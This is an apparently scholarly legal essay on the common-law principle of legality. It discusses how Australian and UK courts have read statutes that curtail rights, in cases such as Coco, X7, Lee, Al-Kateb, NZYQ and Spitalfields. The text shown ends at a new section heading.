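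Ms Saeed applied from abroad. Officials checked her claimed work experience, concluded that it was false, and refused her a visa without giving her a chance to answer. The High Court held that the code did not deal with applicants in her position, so the common law still protected them. The judges accepted that Parliament had been trying to reverse the 2001 decision, but said that ministers' statements, "however clear or emphatic", could not replace the words of the Act.

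If the principle is only a prediction of what Parliament intended, this result is difficult to justify, because a prediction should give way to good evidence of actual intention, which the minister had supplied. It is also hard to believe that a Parliament that wanted to cut back hearing rights for applicants in Australia meant to leave the common law intact for applicants overseas. If the principle is a constitutional norm, Ms Saeed should win, because Parliament had not removed her right in words that she or her lawyer could have read in the Act.

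Lord Sales's version falls between the two. He wants courts to find Parliament's intention mainly in the text, so that people have fair notice of the law, and this helps Ms Saeed. But his version seems to help the minister where the text leaves a case unclear, because he would then let judges consult background materials to work out what the enacting Parliament would have decided if it had addressed the question directly.

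### Can the prediction survive modern legislation?

McHugh's evidence is weaker than it looks, because the prediction was that Parliament would use clear words when it restricted rights, not that it would leave them alone. A legislature that regularly restricts rights in express words fits that prediction. To refute it, a critic needs cases in which Parliament meant to restrict a right but used only general words.

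Such cases exist, and *Potter* may be one. The 1901 Act originally exempted people who had formerly lived permanently in Australia, but Parliament later repealed the exemption. Isaacs took the repeal as a sign of what Parliament wanted. Higgins saw "not one hint" in the Act that Parliament cared where a person had been born. O'Connor illustrated his reasoning with an Australian boy who goes to England for his education and comes home. It is easy to believe that the Parliament of 1901 would have let that boy in, but much less obvious that it would have made the same exception for a man who spoke only Chinese and had lived in China since he was five.

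The prediction also offers the least protection where people are likely to need it most. In *Bropho*, the High Court said that if people stop regarding a right as fundamental, the presumption in its favour may weaken or disappear. A legislature that is consistently hostile to asylum seekers' procedural rights would therefore gradually weaken the presumption that its statutes preserve them. Lord Sales can reply that a legislature may remain committed to fair treatment in general despite making many exceptions in one field. But the judge then has to decide how general the commitment is, and evidence of political practice will not settle that.

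### What authorises judges to protect a right that Parliament meant to curtail?

The constitutional account fits decisions such as *Nolan* and *Saeed* better, but its supporters have to explain where the judges' authority comes from. Blaker finds it in history, but early judges also protected freedom of contract, and they read taxing statutes strictly for similar reasons. In 1905 O'Connor himself refused to let a statute restrict people's common law right to make their own contracts any further than its language required. A court relying on this history alone would have to explain why it should protect a visa applicant's hearing more closely than a company's freedom to set its own terms.

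A better answer starts from Lord Sales's own point that judges cannot decline to decide a case because a statute is unclear. They therefore need a rule for unclear statutes, and must supply one if Parliament has not. Australian and British legislatures have worked with the principle of legality for generations without abolishing it, and can displace it in any Act with clear words. That gives judges authority to interpret Parliament's silence, but not to ignore what Parliament has said.

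The line between the two is not always clear. *The Principle of Legality*, an essay written for the twelfth anniversary of *Electrolux*, illustrates this with the British case of *Anufrijeva* (2003). Officials refused Ms Anufrijeva's asylum claim in November 1999 and stopped her welfare payments, but did not tell her of the refusal until April 2000. The regulations ended her entitlement on the date the Home Secretary "recorded" the claim as determined. A majority in the House of Lords held that a determination had no legal effect until officials had told her about it, because people cannot challenge a decision they do not know about. Lord Bingham dissented. He disliked what the officials had done, but he thought the regulations were clear and that giving effect to clear legislation was itself part of the rule of law.

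## Coco, X7 and Lee on how clear the words must be

The judges in *Anufrijeva* disagreed about whether one set of regulations was clear enough to override a basic right. Express words seldom cause this difficulty, and most hard cases concern necessary implication. The High Court of Australia set a demanding test for such implications in *Coco v The Queen* (1994), and its judges split over how to apply it in two 2013 cases.

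### A power to listen and a power to enter

Queensland's Invasion of Privacy Act 1971 restricted the use of listening devices but let police use one with a judge's approval. Police who had this approval entered private premises to install a device, and prosecutors wanted to use the recordings against Coco. The Act limited the use of unlawfully obtained conversations as evidence, so it mattered whether the approval covered the entry.

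The police understandably thought the Act had authorised them to enter, because a hidden microphone is often useless unless somebody can plant it, and they would not ask a suspect for permission. But entering a building without permission is a trespass, the same wrong for which Entick sued in 1765, and it is a separate act from listening to a conversation. The contents list in the reprint published by the Queensland Government (2000) also separates the two subjects. Section 43 is headed "Prohibition on use of listening devices", while unlawful entry of dwelling houses has its own part of the Act.

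The High Court held that the power to approve the use of a device did not include a power to approve a trespass. The approval was still worth having, because police can use a device without trespassing, for example by giving it to someone the suspect has invited in. A bench of seven judges reversed the Queensland Court of Appeal's decision in April 1994, according to the case history on Queensland Judgments. The US Supreme Court had reached the opposite result about secret entry in *Dalia v United States* (1979).

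In *Coco*, four judges jointly stated the test that Bruce Chen's *The Principle of Legality* describes as the authoritative Australian version. They required some sign that the legislature had both "directed its attention to the question" of curtailing the right and "determined upon" curtailing it. Attention alone is not enough, because a legislature may consider curtailing a right and decide against it.

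The judges added that general words "will rarely be sufficient", because they are often ambiguous about whether they affect the right. In *Simms*, Lord Steyn was willing to apply the principle of legality to unambiguous text. *Coco* reaches much the same result by treating generality as a kind of ambiguity.

### Necessary, not merely reasonable

Under a narrow exception in *Coco*, an implication can displace the presumption if the provision would otherwise be "inoperative or meaningless" (Meagher 2023, *Fundamental Rights and Necessary Implication*). The police in *Coco* could not meet that standard, because section 43 still worked without secret entry.

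Lord Hobhouse gave the British version in *Morgan Grenfell* (2002), the tax inspector case. He said that a necessary implication must follow from the express words of the statute, read in their context. He treated this as a question of language and logic, not of what Parliament would sensibly have done.

The police in *Coco* would have lost under either version. Secret entry makes surveillance easier, and the Queensland Parliament might well have agreed to it if asked, but a power to approve listening does not entail a power to approve trespass. The versions differ in that a judge applying Lord Hobhouse's works out what the express words commit Parliament to, while a judge applying *Coco* considers what would remain of the provision without the implication. Something nearly always remains, so the Australian exception is, on its face, harder to satisfy.

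### X7 and questions about a pending charge

In November 2010 Australian police arrested a man known in court as X7 and charged him with conspiring to import drugs, traffic them and deal with the proceeds. While he was in custody, the Australian Crime Commission, a federal body that investigates organised crime, summoned him for questioning. He answered an examiner's questions about the alleged offences, but the next day he refused to answer any more. The examiner said he would face a further charge for refusing, with a sentence of up to five years in prison.

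People can normally refuse to answer questions if the answers might incriminate them. In *X7 v Australian Crime Commission* (2013), heard by the High Court of Australia, everyone accepted that Parliament had removed this privilege for the Commission's examinations. The dispute was about whether an examiner could make a person awaiting trial answer questions about the crime he was charged with.

Section 28 of the Australian Crime Commission Act 2002 let an examiner "summon a person" to give evidence. Section 30 made it an offence to refuse to answer a question the examiner required the person to answer. Neither section mentioned pending charges. As safeguards, the Act required examinations to take place in private and barred prosecutors from putting the answers in evidence if the person had first claimed the privilege against self-incrimination. The examiner also had to restrict publication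 if it might "prejudice the fair trial of a person who has been ...". In this case the examiner had kept the answers from the police and prosecutors handling X7's charges.

X7 won by three votes to two in June 2013. Hayne and Bell, who wrote the main judgment, thought that keeping an accused person's answers secret from the prosecution did not solve the problem. An accused person can normally wait to see the prosecution's evidence and then decide what to contest. Suppose he has admitted to an examiner that he rented the warehouse where police found the drugs. His lawyer cannot then suggest to the jury that somebody else rented it, because a lawyer may not run a case that contradicts the client's instructions. The prosecution gains an advantage even if it never learns what he said. Hayne and Bell held that general words are not enough to change criminal justice so deeply.

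They accepted that an implication could do so, but it had to be "necessary, not just available or somehow thought to be desirable". That is close to Lord Hobhouse's distinction. They then considered whether their narrow reading would defeat the purpose of the Act. Before ordering a special investigation, the Commission's board had to consider whether ordinary police methods were likely to be effective, which Hayne and Bell took to mean effective enough to lead to charges. Once police had charged somebody, the special power had served its purpose against that person. The words about fair trials still had a use, because they protected suspects whom police had not yet charged.

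Chief Justice French and Justice Crennan dissented. They thought that the reference to a person who "has been" charged showed that examiners could question people awaiting trial, and that the Commission could not investigate a criminal group properly if it had to stop questioning a member as soon as a prosecutor charged him. The majority had barred only questions about the subject of the pending charge. That limit could still hamper an investigation in a case like X7's, because he was charged with conspiracies, and questions about the rest of a conspiracy will often be questions about the charge.

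The history of the Act was also awkward for the majority. An earlier version had expressly allowed people awaiting trial to refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them on the pending charge, and Parliament repealed that protection in 2001. The repeal suggests that Parliament had considered these people specifically. Hayne and Bell gave it almost no weight, partly because the earlier law concerned a different body, the National Crime Authority. That reason is weak, because the Commission replaced the Authority and took over its Act, which Parliament amended and renamed.

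A stronger defence of the result is that a person reading the Act in 2010 could not have seen the repealed section. Without the exception, only general words remained, and *Coco* requires more. In *Saeed*, the High Court had likewise refused to let clear evidence of what ministers wanted make up for a gap in the text.

Justice Kiefel, the third member of the majority, applied *Coco* most directly. She said that irresistible clearness "is not a low standard", and could not find that the legislature had considered the questioning of people awaiting trial. In 2015 Parliament amended the Act to expressly allow examinations after charge.

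### Lee and the purpose of confiscation

Less than four months after *X7*, the court decided a very similar question the other way. Police had charged a father and son, Seong Won Lee and Jason Lee, with drug and firearm offences, and Jason Lee also with money laundering. The New South Wales Crime Commission wanted to confiscate property and asked the state's Supreme Court to order both men to answer questions on oath. The first judge refused because the questions would overlap with the criminal charges. The state's Court of Appeal disagreed and made the order, and the Lees appealed.

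*Lee v New South Wales Crime Commission* (2013), decided by the High Court of Australia, concerned the Criminal Assets Recovery Act 1990. Section 31D let the Supreme Court order a person to be examined "concerning the affairs of the affected person", including the nature and location of the affected person's property. These words are as general as those in *X7*. Another section removed the privilege against self-incrimination. If the person objected to answering, prosecutors could not use the answer as evidence, but they could use whatever it led them to, such as the records of a bank the person had named.

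Other parts of the Act did mention people facing charges. A court could confiscate property because of serious criminal activity "whether or not the person has been charged" and even if a jury had acquitted them. Under section 63, the court could not halt a confiscation case merely because a criminal case had begun.

The Lees lost by four votes to three. French and Crennan, the dissenters in *X7*, were now in the majority with Justices Gageler and Keane, who had not sat in the earlier case. Hayne, Kiefel and Bell dissented. Hayne protested that nothing had changed between the two cases except "the composition of the Bench". French replied that the statutes differed in text and purpose, and said he was not questioning the principles in *X7*.

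The judges agreed that only express words or a necessary implication could curtail a right. They disagreed about how much a statute's purpose and context could contribute to the implication. French thought that a clear enough purpose may leave a court unable to choose a reading that favours the right. Gageler and Keane went further, in a passage that Dziedzic quotes in *Digging Down to the Principle of Legality*. They thought that the principle had at most a limited role where one of an Act's objects is to curtail the right, and that it is of little help to presume against "the very thing the legislature sets out to achieve".

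Dziedzic explains that the minority thought this assumed the answer. A legislature can intend to take criminals' property without intending that people be questioned about crimes for which they are awaiting trial. Purpose is a risky guide because almost any intrusive power serves a worthy purpose if described broadly enough. The police in *Coco*, for example, were also trying to detect serious crime.

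On the strict wording of *Coco*, the minority had the better argument. Section 31D would not have been inoperative or meaningless without the disputed power, since courts could still have used it to question people who faced no charges, or to ask an accused person about unrelated property. The majority's best point was that, on the face of the Act, legislators had thought about people awaiting trial and had decided that confiscation cases against them should go ahead. It is reasonable to infer that the ordinary tools for conducting those cases remain available, but Lord Hobhouse required the implication to be necessary as well as reasonable.

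French also relied on the fact that a court, not an official, would control the questioning. Judges had long supervised compulsory examinations of bankrupts and company directors. In *Hamilton v Oades* (1989), the High Court had allowed a liquidator to question a director who already faced criminal charges. French thought looking for the proceeds of crime was somewhat like looking for a bankrupt's assets. Hayne and Kiefel thought the bankruptcy and company cases came from their own long history and did not support a new kind of examination.

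A judge can stop oppressive questions and restrict who hears the answers. These powers make abuse less likely, but they do not remove the harm described in *X7*, because an accused person's answers limit the defence he can run at trial, whoever asks the questions. French accepted *X7*'s description of that harm but argued that the legislature had authorised it.

Secrecy failed in the Lees' own trial. The New South Wales Crime Commission had separately examined both men under another Act, and prosecutors received the transcripts despite an order against publication. A state appeal court upheld the convictions, but the High Court set them aside in 2014.

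### Has the test loosened?

Dan Meagher, an Australian legal academic, thinks the High Court no longer holds necessary implications to the standard in *Coco*. He attributes the change to the "modern approach" to interpretation, in which a judge considers context and purpose from the start instead of waiting for an ambiguity. Meagher argues that when judges apply this approach to a statute that affects rights, they can find a necessary implication even though the provision would have worked without it.

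Two later decisions about the building industry support him, because in each the High Court read an implication into an Act that would have had meaning without it. *Probuild* (2018) concerned a New South Wales Act that lets adjudicators decide quickly how much a builder should receive while work continues. The Act did not expressly stop courts from reviewing an adjudicator's ordinary legal errors, but the judges held that it did so by implication, because court challenges would defeat the aim of fast payment. *Mann v Paterson Constructions* (2019) concerned a Victorian Act that restricts payment for changes to a building contract. The court held that the Act also removed a builder's separate common law claim for the reasonable value of such changes, although it did not mention that claim.

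*Roy v O'Neill* (2020), which Meagher also discusses, is weaker evidence. Police went to a woman's front door to check whether she was obeying an order not to drink, and the court held by three votes to two that they had not trespassed. The majority relied mainly on the common law permission for any visitor to walk up to a door and knock, so they did not need to find an implied power to trespass in a statute.

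The court still applies the stricter standard in some cases. In *Stephens v The Queen* (2022), it declined to apply a change in the law on old sexual offences to a trial that had already begun, because the legislature had not made clear that the change covered such trials. The contrast with the building cases suggests that judges want clearer language when a law affects a criminal trial than when it affects a builder's payment. A standard that varies in this way is defensible, but *Coco* does not describe one.

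Meagher is right that the High Court has moved away from the words of *Coco*, though this is partly a return to its earlier approach. In *Mortimer v Brown* (1970), the court relied on the purpose of a companies statute to hold that the statute removed the privilege against self-incrimination. *Coco* may have been stricter than the cases before and after it. However, a drafter cannot safely rely on the looser decisions, because *X7* and *Lee* were each decided by a single vote.

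### Sample wordings

The wordings below are invented, though most are based on the statutes in these cases. The results are predictions of how an Australian court would rule, leaving aside any constitutional limit on the legislature.

| Wording | Disputed act | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "A judge may approve the use of a listening device." | Police enter a home secretly to install one | Unlawful, as in *Coco* |
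| "A judge may approve the use of a listening device and entry to premises to install it." | The same | Lawful, because the words are express |
| "A judge may approve the use of a listening device. Police must later tell the occupier of any home that they entered secretly to install it." | The same | Lawful by necessary implication, because the duty to tell the occupier would otherwise be meaningless |
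| "An examiner may require any person to answer any question." | An official questions an accused person about the pending charge | Unlawful, as in *X7* |
| "A court may order any person to answer questions about property. It may confiscate property whether or not the owner faces charges, and pending charges are no reason to delay." | A court orders an accused person to answer questions that overlap with the charge | Probably lawful, as in *Lee*, but three of seven judges disagreed |
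| "An examiner may question a person about an offence after that person has been charged with it." | An official questions an accused person about the pending charge | Lawful, because the words are express |

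## Al-Kateb v Godwin and detention without a time limit

In *X7* and *Lee*, the High Court of Australia divided over what officials could ask people awaiting trial. Nine years earlier, in *Al-Kateb v Godwin*, it had divided four to three over whether officials had to detain, possibly for life, a man who was not accused of any crime.

### A man no country would take

Ahmed Al-Kateb, a Palestinian, was born in Kuwait in 1976 and spent most of his life there, but he was not a citizen of any country. He reached Australia by boat in December 2000 without a passport or a visa, and immigration officers detained him. Officials refused him a protection visa, and by May 2002 he had lost his court challenges to the refusal. In June he asked to leave Australia for Kuwait or, failing that, Gaza.

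Officials looked into sending Al-Kateb to Kuwait, Egypt, Syria, Jordan and the Palestinian territories, without success. In April 2003 a Federal Court judge accepted that officials were taking reasonable steps and found no real prospect of removing him in the reasonably foreseeable future, but still refused to order his release. Later that month a higher bench ruled in favour of another detainee in much the same position, and the government agreed to release Al-Kateb on conditions while he appealed. The High Court of Australia decided his appeal in *Al-Kateb v Godwin* (2004).

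Three sections of the Migration Act 1958 governed his detention:

- Section 189 required officers to detain any "unlawful non-citizen", meaning a non-citizen without a visa.
- Section 196 required them to keep the person in detention "until" removal, deportation or the grant of a visa.
- Section 198 required them to remove the person "as soon as reasonably practicable" after a written request to leave or the final refusal of a visa.

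These were duties, so officers could not consider whether a detainee was dangerous, ill or likely to abscond. Al-Kateb had no visa, the deportation power did not apply to him, and nobody could remove him, so none of the events that would end his detention was foreseeable.

### The majority's reading of "until"

Justice Hayne, in the majority, accepted that the principle of legality applied, but he thought the words of these sections, which he called "intractable", were clear enough to displace it. Detention had to continue until one of the listed events happened, and the only time limit was the duty to remove a person as soon as reasonably practicable, which does not mean "soon". Removal might depend on events in the Middle East that no judge could predict, so nobody could say it would never happen.

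Hayne also doubted that a court could apply a narrower reading in practice. If the duty to detain lapsed when removal became unlikely, something would have to revive it. The Act did not specify whether a renewed possibility of removal would be enough, or what should happen while another country was still considering a request.

Justice McHugh described Al-Kateb's position as "tragic" but agreed that the words were too clear for the presumption to affect them. He relied particularly on section 196(3), which prevented the release, "even by a court", of an unlawful non-citizen without a visa, except for removal or deportation.

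### Gleeson's answer from silence

Chief Justice Gleeson, dissenting, replied that section 196(3) could refer only to lawful detention, because the Constitution does not let Parliament stop courts from freeing people whom officials hold unlawfully. The subsection therefore could not settle whether Al-Kateb's detention was lawful.

In Gleeson's view, the Act assumed that officers would be able to remove people and did not say what should happen if they could not. It could mean that Al-Kateb had to stay in detention until he was removed, even if that meant for life, or only while removal was a practical possibility. Gleeson chose the second meaning because *Coco* required a sign that Parliament had consciously decided on the first, and he found none. He wrote that the possibility of indefinite detention was "not one to be dealt with by implication".

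He also relied on the fact that detention was mandatory. He would more readily have accepted that Parliament intended indefinite detention if it had let officials consider whether each person was dangerous or likely to abscond. On his reading, the duty to detain was only suspended and would revive if removal became practicable. Meanwhile, a court could require the person to report to officials. Hayne objected that a court must end unlawful detention and has no power to substitute other restrictions.

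Justice Gummow, who also dissented, relied on *Koon Wing Lau v Calwell* (1949). One statute in that case let officials hold a person "pending his deportation and until he is placed on board a vessel". Justice Dixon had read it as allowing detention only for a reasonable time, even though it contained the word "until". Justice Hayne answered that the Migration Act set its own standard for the timing of removal, so judges could not add another.

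### Which side read the words better?

The majority had the better argument on the words alone. Section 196 lists the events that end detention, and a poor prospect of removal is not one of them. Justice Edelman, a current judge of the court, reviewed the question in a speech, *Overturning Al-Kateb v Godwin* (Samuel Griffith Society, 2024). He found little in the text or context to support the dissenters' reading apart from the principle of legality. With that principle included, he thought the arguments were arguably finely balanced.

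The judges had to take the principle of legality into account, however, and the majority applied it less strictly than *Coco* did. An instruction can be clear even though its author never considered an unusual case. Suppose a shop owner tells an assistant to keep a parcel until the customer collects it, and the customer dies. Read literally, the instruction requires the assistant to keep the parcel forever, but it does not show that the owner decided this. *Coco* requires evidence of such a decision. In *X7*, Hayne himself declined to read a general power of questioning literally. Section 196 is more specific than that power because it says when detention ends, but it does not mention people whom nobody can remove, just as the power in *X7* did not mention people awaiting trial.

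Section 196 also contained an example of clear words. In 2003 Parliament had added subsections covering people awaiting deportation and people whose visas the government had cancelled on character grounds. Their detention was to continue "whether or not there is a real likelihood" of removal in the reasonably foreseeable future. Under another new subsection, courts were not to infer from this that other detainees should go free. Gummow mentioned the amendments only to explain that they did not apply to Al-Kateb. They still help Al-Kateb's side, because they show that Parliament could address the problem directly and had not done so for people like him.

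Gleeson's presumption about unclear words would probably not have helped the people covered by the amendments, because Parliament had considered their situation and stated the result.

### Why English and American judges found a limit

In the English case *Hardial Singh* (1983), the Home Office was holding an Indian man for deportation after he had served a prison sentence. The Immigration Act 1971 set no time limit on such detention. Mr Justice Woolf reasoned that Parliament had given the power to detain so that officials could carry out deportations, and that the power was therefore "impliedly limited to a period which is reasonably necessary for that purpose".

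The US Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Zadvydas v Davis* (2001), by five votes to four. Under a federal statute, the government "may" detain certain people beyond the normal removal period. The majority read this as allowing detention only while removal was reasonably foreseeable, and treated six months as presumptively reasonable.

Hayne distinguished *Hardial Singh* partly because it concerned a discretionary power. The difference matters because a power that officials may use for a purpose naturally ends when they can no longer achieve that purpose, whereas a duty to detain somebody until a stated event leaves less room for an implied limit.

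The US and Australian constitutions also differ. The US Constitution forbids the government from depriving anyone of liberty without due process of law, and the majority in *Zadvydas* read the statute narrowly to avoid a serious conflict with that guarantee. Australia has no national bill of rights. McHugh acknowledged that many people would think this a just criticism of the country, but said that voters would have to add one by amending the Constitution. The wording of the statute better explains the English result, which cannot rest on a constitutional guarantee because Woolf found a limit without having the power to strike down an Act. Parliament could therefore remove the English limit with clear words, while Congress would still have to satisfy the US Constitution.

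Al-Kateb also argued that his detention breached the Australian Constitution, which reserves the power to punish for the courts. The same four judges who ruled against him on the statute rejected this argument. McHugh thought detention was not punishment if its purpose was to keep a person available for deportation or out of the Australian community. He said that Parliament and those who introduced such laws would have to answer to "the electors", to international bodies and "to history".

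Lord Hoffmann relied on political accountability in *Simms* as a reason to demand clear words. Once a court finds the words clear, accountability is the only protection left, and it is a weak one for detained people who cannot vote. It did bring some change in 2005, when Parliament let the minister grant a visa to any detainee or allow a detainee to live in the community. Parliament also required the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who independently investigates complaints about government, to review the detention of anyone held for two years or more. But the duty to detain remained, and release depended on the minister's choice.

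### NZYQ and the constitutional limit

The High Court of Australia overruled half of *Al-Kateb* in *NZYQ v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs* (2023). NZYQ is the court's pseudonym for a stateless Rohingya man from Myanmar who came to Australia by boat in 2012. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to a sexual offence against a child. When he left prison on parole in 2018, officers put him in immigration detention. Officials accepted that he was a refugee but refused him a visa because they considered him a danger to the community.

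Australia could not send NZYQ back to persecution in Myanmar, and it had never managed to send anyone with a conviction like his to a country where that person was not a citizen. Ten weeks before the hearing, the minister told officials to ask the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand to take him. Three quickly refused. An American official promised to "have a hard look", but had given no further substantive reply when the hearing ended on 8 November 2023. The court ordered NZYQ's release that day.

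All seven judges declined to reconsider the majority's reading of the statute in *Al-Kateb*. They said the earlier judges had not overlooked any principle of interpretation and had disagreed only about how to apply the principles to the text. Parliament had since amended the Act many times without changing the crucial words, and added provisions on the assumption that the majority was right.

Parliament's failure to change a statute is weak evidence under a principle that demands clear words. The 2005 amendments are better evidence, because the official explanation of the minister's new power to grant visas referred to detainees whose removal was "not practicable in the foreseeable future". In 2004, Gleeson had found no sign that Parliament had thought about such people.

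The High Court did overrule the constitutional part of *Al-Kateb*, because it conflicted with *Lim* (1992), an earlier High Court case about detained Cambodian asylum seekers. Under *Lim*, detention by officials normally counts as punishment, which only a court can impose. The exception is detention that can reasonably be seen as necessary for a legitimate purpose other than punishment, such as removing a person or deciding a visa application. Holding somebody for removal does not meet that test if there is no real prospect of removing them in the reasonably foreseeable future.

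The government proposed another purpose, to separate the person from the Australian community until removal, if that ever happened. The judges replied that the separation consisted of detention, so this amounted to detaining people in order to detain them. Edelman, reasoning slightly differently, thought that removal remained a genuine purpose of the law even if it would fail in some cases, but that detaining the people who could not be removed was not reasonably necessary to achieve it.

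The court therefore held that sections 189 and 196 clearly authorised NZYQ's detention but were invalid as they applied to him. A win on Gleeson's reading would have been less secure, because Parliament could have reversed it by extending the 2003 wording to everyone, whereas it cannot amend the Constitution by passing an ordinary Act.

### The releases and what followed

*NZYQ* led to the immediate release of 149 people, according to *Navigating Continuity and Change* (2026), an article in the UNSW Law Journal. The Department of Home Affairs' *Freedom of Information Request* (2025) records a total of 303 by 12 May 2025. Many of those released had served sentences for serious crimes, and the government came under intense pressure to protect the public.

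Within days Parliament passed an emergency law under which those released could be required to wear ankle monitors, obey curfews and get approval for some kinds of work. The Canberra Times' *Home Affairs department reveals arrests of released detainees* reported that the response cost more than A$13 million and that 113 people had to wear monitors. In December 2023 Parliament also let courts order the detention of serious offenders who posed an unacceptable risk of committing further serious crimes. The judges in *NZYQ* had said their decision did not rule out such a law.

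In *YBFZ* (2024) the High Court struck down the rule imposing monitors and curfews, again because it allowed officials to punish people. Before that ruling, 150 of the 224 people on the special visa wore monitors and 130 had curfews. By the end of the month, 24 wore monitors and 18 had curfews, according to The Nightly's *Less than one in 10 former immigration detainees wearing ankle monitors*.

The government has also made an agreement for Nauru, a small Pacific island state, to take the group. Asia Pacific Report's *‘New level of bastardry’* quotes Senator Shoebridge's accusation that ministers were willing to harm more people to solve a political problem. *NZYQ* allows officials to detain a person again once there is a real prospect of removal. An agreement with another country can create that prospect, so the constitutional limit protects people only while no country will take them. The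 United States has also turned to third countries, and Law360's *Justices Allow Third-Country Removals To Resume, For Now* reports that its Supreme Court has let such removals resume while it considers whether they are lawful.

People Australia had detained unlawfully could also seek damages. Safwat Abdel-Hady, an Austrian citizen with a severe blood-clotting disorder, was in immigration detention from August 2017 to February 2024. The government accepted that from July 2022 he was too ill to fly on any commercial aircraft, so there was no real prospect of removing him. It admitted that his detention from then on was unlawful, but argued that it should not have to pay for the period before *NZYQ*, when its officers were following the law as declared by the High Court in *Al-Kateb*.

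The High Court of Australia unanimously rejected that defence in June 2026, in *Abdel-Hady v Commonwealth of Australia* (2026). Under *NZYQ*, the sections had always been invalid as applied to people with no real prospect of removal, including during the 19 years when *Al-Kateb* stood. Three of the judges said the proposed immunity would be "an inversion, if not a perversion, of constitutional principle", as quoted in the World Socialist Web Site's *Australian High Court rejects Labor government’s demand for immunity for illegal detentions* (2026). In *Government Liability for False Imprisonment*, Rock (2026) calls the ruling a large step towards the many claims that lawyers had expected after *NZYQ*. The Australian Lawyers Alliance's *High Court opens path to compensation for unlawful detention* (2026) cites earlier estimates of up to 340 potential claimants.

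## Spitalfields and the question of which rights count

The judges in *Al-Kateb* disagreed about whether Parliament had clearly taken away a man's liberty, but nobody doubted that the principle of legality protects liberty. In other cases the parties argue about whether the principle protects the right at all. If the court does not regard the right as fundamental, it will give general words their ordinary meaning, and the government will usually win.

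### A councillor's vote

The Spitalfields Historic Building Trust opposed plans to redevelop an old brewery in east London. In April 2021 five councillors on a committee of Tower Hamlets council considered the plans and put off a decision. By September the committee's membership had changed, and only three of the five remained. Under a standing order, one of the council's rules of procedure, only councillors who had attended the earlier meeting could vote. The three approved the plans by two votes to one, according to the summary of the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *R (on the application of The Spitalfields Historic Building Trust)* (2025).

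The council had made this rule under the Local Government Act 1972, which lets a council make standing orders "for the regulation of their proceedings and business". The Trust argued that such general words did not let a council stop an elected member from voting, because a member who cannot vote cannot represent her constituents.

All five judges rejected this argument in March 2025. Lord Sales, who wrote the judgment, thought a power to regulate proceedings plainly includes a power to decide who may vote. In his view, the principle of legality did not apply because the common law does not recognise a councillor's vote as an established right outside the statutory scheme, which itself lets councils regulate voting. He added that the law had long barred biased councillors from voting, and that the rights at stake really belonged to local residents, who need a council that can take effective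 and lawful decisions.

These last two points are more convincing than the one about where the right comes from. Lord Sales accepted elsewhere in the judgment that the common law had recognised members' entitlement to vote before Parliament reformed town corporations in 1835. In *The principle of legality and heightened-scrutiny rationality review* (Public Law for Everyone), Mark Elliott therefore finds the distinction between common law and statutory rights questionable on the facts, but does not say that the Trust should have won.

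### The right to vote and the right to become a citizen

Lord Sales relied on *Moohan v Lord Advocate* (2014), in which prisoners challenged an Act of the Scottish Parliament that stopped them from voting in the referendum on Scottish independence. They argued that voting was a basic common law right. The Supreme Court replied that royal charters and Acts of Parliament had created the right to vote, and that judges should not develop the common law to add to Parliament's rules. Lady Hale said the common law had never recognised universal suffrage, though it "would be wonderful" if it had.

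*R (O) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2022) concerned a child who was born in Britain in 2007 and had lived there ever since. The British Nationality Act 1981 entitled O to register as a citizen after ten years, but O's mother, who lived on state benefits, could not afford the fee. The fee was £1,012 by the time of the judgment, although processing an application cost the Home Office only about £372. The rest helped pay for other parts of the immigration system.

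O's lawyers argued that Parliament, in granting a general power to set fees, could not have meant to let ministers make the right to citizenship worthless. The Supreme Court held that this right came from statute alone, so the principle of legality did not protect it. The Immigration Act 2014 also expressly let ministers take the cost of other immigration work into account when they set fees. O's side succeeded in the lower courts on a different argument, that the Home Secretary had breached a statutory duty to consider children's welfare, and in June 2022 the government introduced a waiver for children who could not afford the fee.

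The contrast with *UNISON* is uncomfortable because in both cases a minister's fee kept people from using rights that Parliament had given them. The employment tribunal fees in *UNISON* were unlawful because they blocked access to a tribunal, which the common law protects, whereas O's fee blocked an application to a government department.

The court had good reason to be cautious in *Moohan*. Parliament has made every extension of the vote since 1832, and judges who recognised a wider common law right would have had to work out its limits themselves. That reason is weaker in *R (O)*, because nobody disputed that O met every condition Parliament had set for becoming a citizen.

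### Rights the courts have accepted

No statute or judgment lists all the rights that the principle of legality protects. The table gives examples that British and Australian courts have accepted. In some of these cases, the judges recognised the right but held that the legislature had overridden it.

| Right | British case | Australian case |
|---|---|---|
| Personal liberty | *Hardial Singh* (1983) | *Al-Kateb* (2004), overridden |
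| Access to the courts | *Witham* (1997), *UNISON* (2017) | *Plaintiff S157* (2003) |
| Legal professional privilege | *Morgan Grenfell* (2002) | *Daniels* (2002) |
| Land and other property | *Morris v Beardmore* (1981), *Ahmed* (2010) | *Coco* (1994) |
| Free expression | *Simms* (2000) | *City of Adelaide* (2013), by-law upheld |
| Silence under questioning | *Smith* (1992), overridden | *X7* (2013) |
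| A fair hearing | *Cooper* (1863) | *Saeed* (2010) |
| A citizen's right to live in the country and return to it | *N3* (2025) | *Potter v Minahan* (1908) |

In *Daniels*, a case close to *Morgan Grenfell*, the High Court of Australia held that the competition regulator's power to demand documents did not extend to privileged ones. In *City of Adelaide*, street preachers challenged a by-law that required them to get permission to preach. In *Smith*, the House of Lords held that British fraud investigators could make a man answer questions after police had charged him, which was the opposite result to *X7*. *N3* concerned people whom the Home Secretary had deprived of British citizenship in decisions that she later withdrew.

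Singh adds freedom from torture. In 2005 the House of Lords held that an immigration tribunal could not admit evidence it knew foreign officials had obtained by torture. Lord Bingham would not let a statute and a procedural rule that never mentioned torture override the common law's long rejection of it.

Most of these rights are old, and many protect people from physical force or help them defend themselves in legal proceedings. Other rights that seem just as important to a modern reader have weaker common law protection. Singh notes that the common law has not always regarded privacy or freedom of assembly as fundamental, and that both came into English law more directly through the Human Rights Act. Lord Scarman did call the privacy of the home fundamental in *Morris v Beardmore*, but the police there had also trespassed. Common law protection is harder to find for someone whose data officials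 collect without entering a house.

Even the right to life has an uncertain place. In *Elgizouli* (2020), the mother of a man suspected of murdering hostages for the Islamic State group challenged Britain's decision to give the United States evidence about him without a promise that he would not be executed. Lord Reed found that the common law treated life as "a value to which the courts attach great significance", rather than as a right in the ordinary legal sense. Britain had executed murderers until the 1960s, so judges could hardly say that the common law had always forbidden the death penalty.

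This uneven list matters less while the Human Rights Act covers most of the gaps. Elliott points out on Public Law for Everyone that some leading political parties now contemplate removing statutory and international human rights protections. Without those protections, people would have to rely much more on the rights the common law recognises.

### Could the principle protect rights created by statute?

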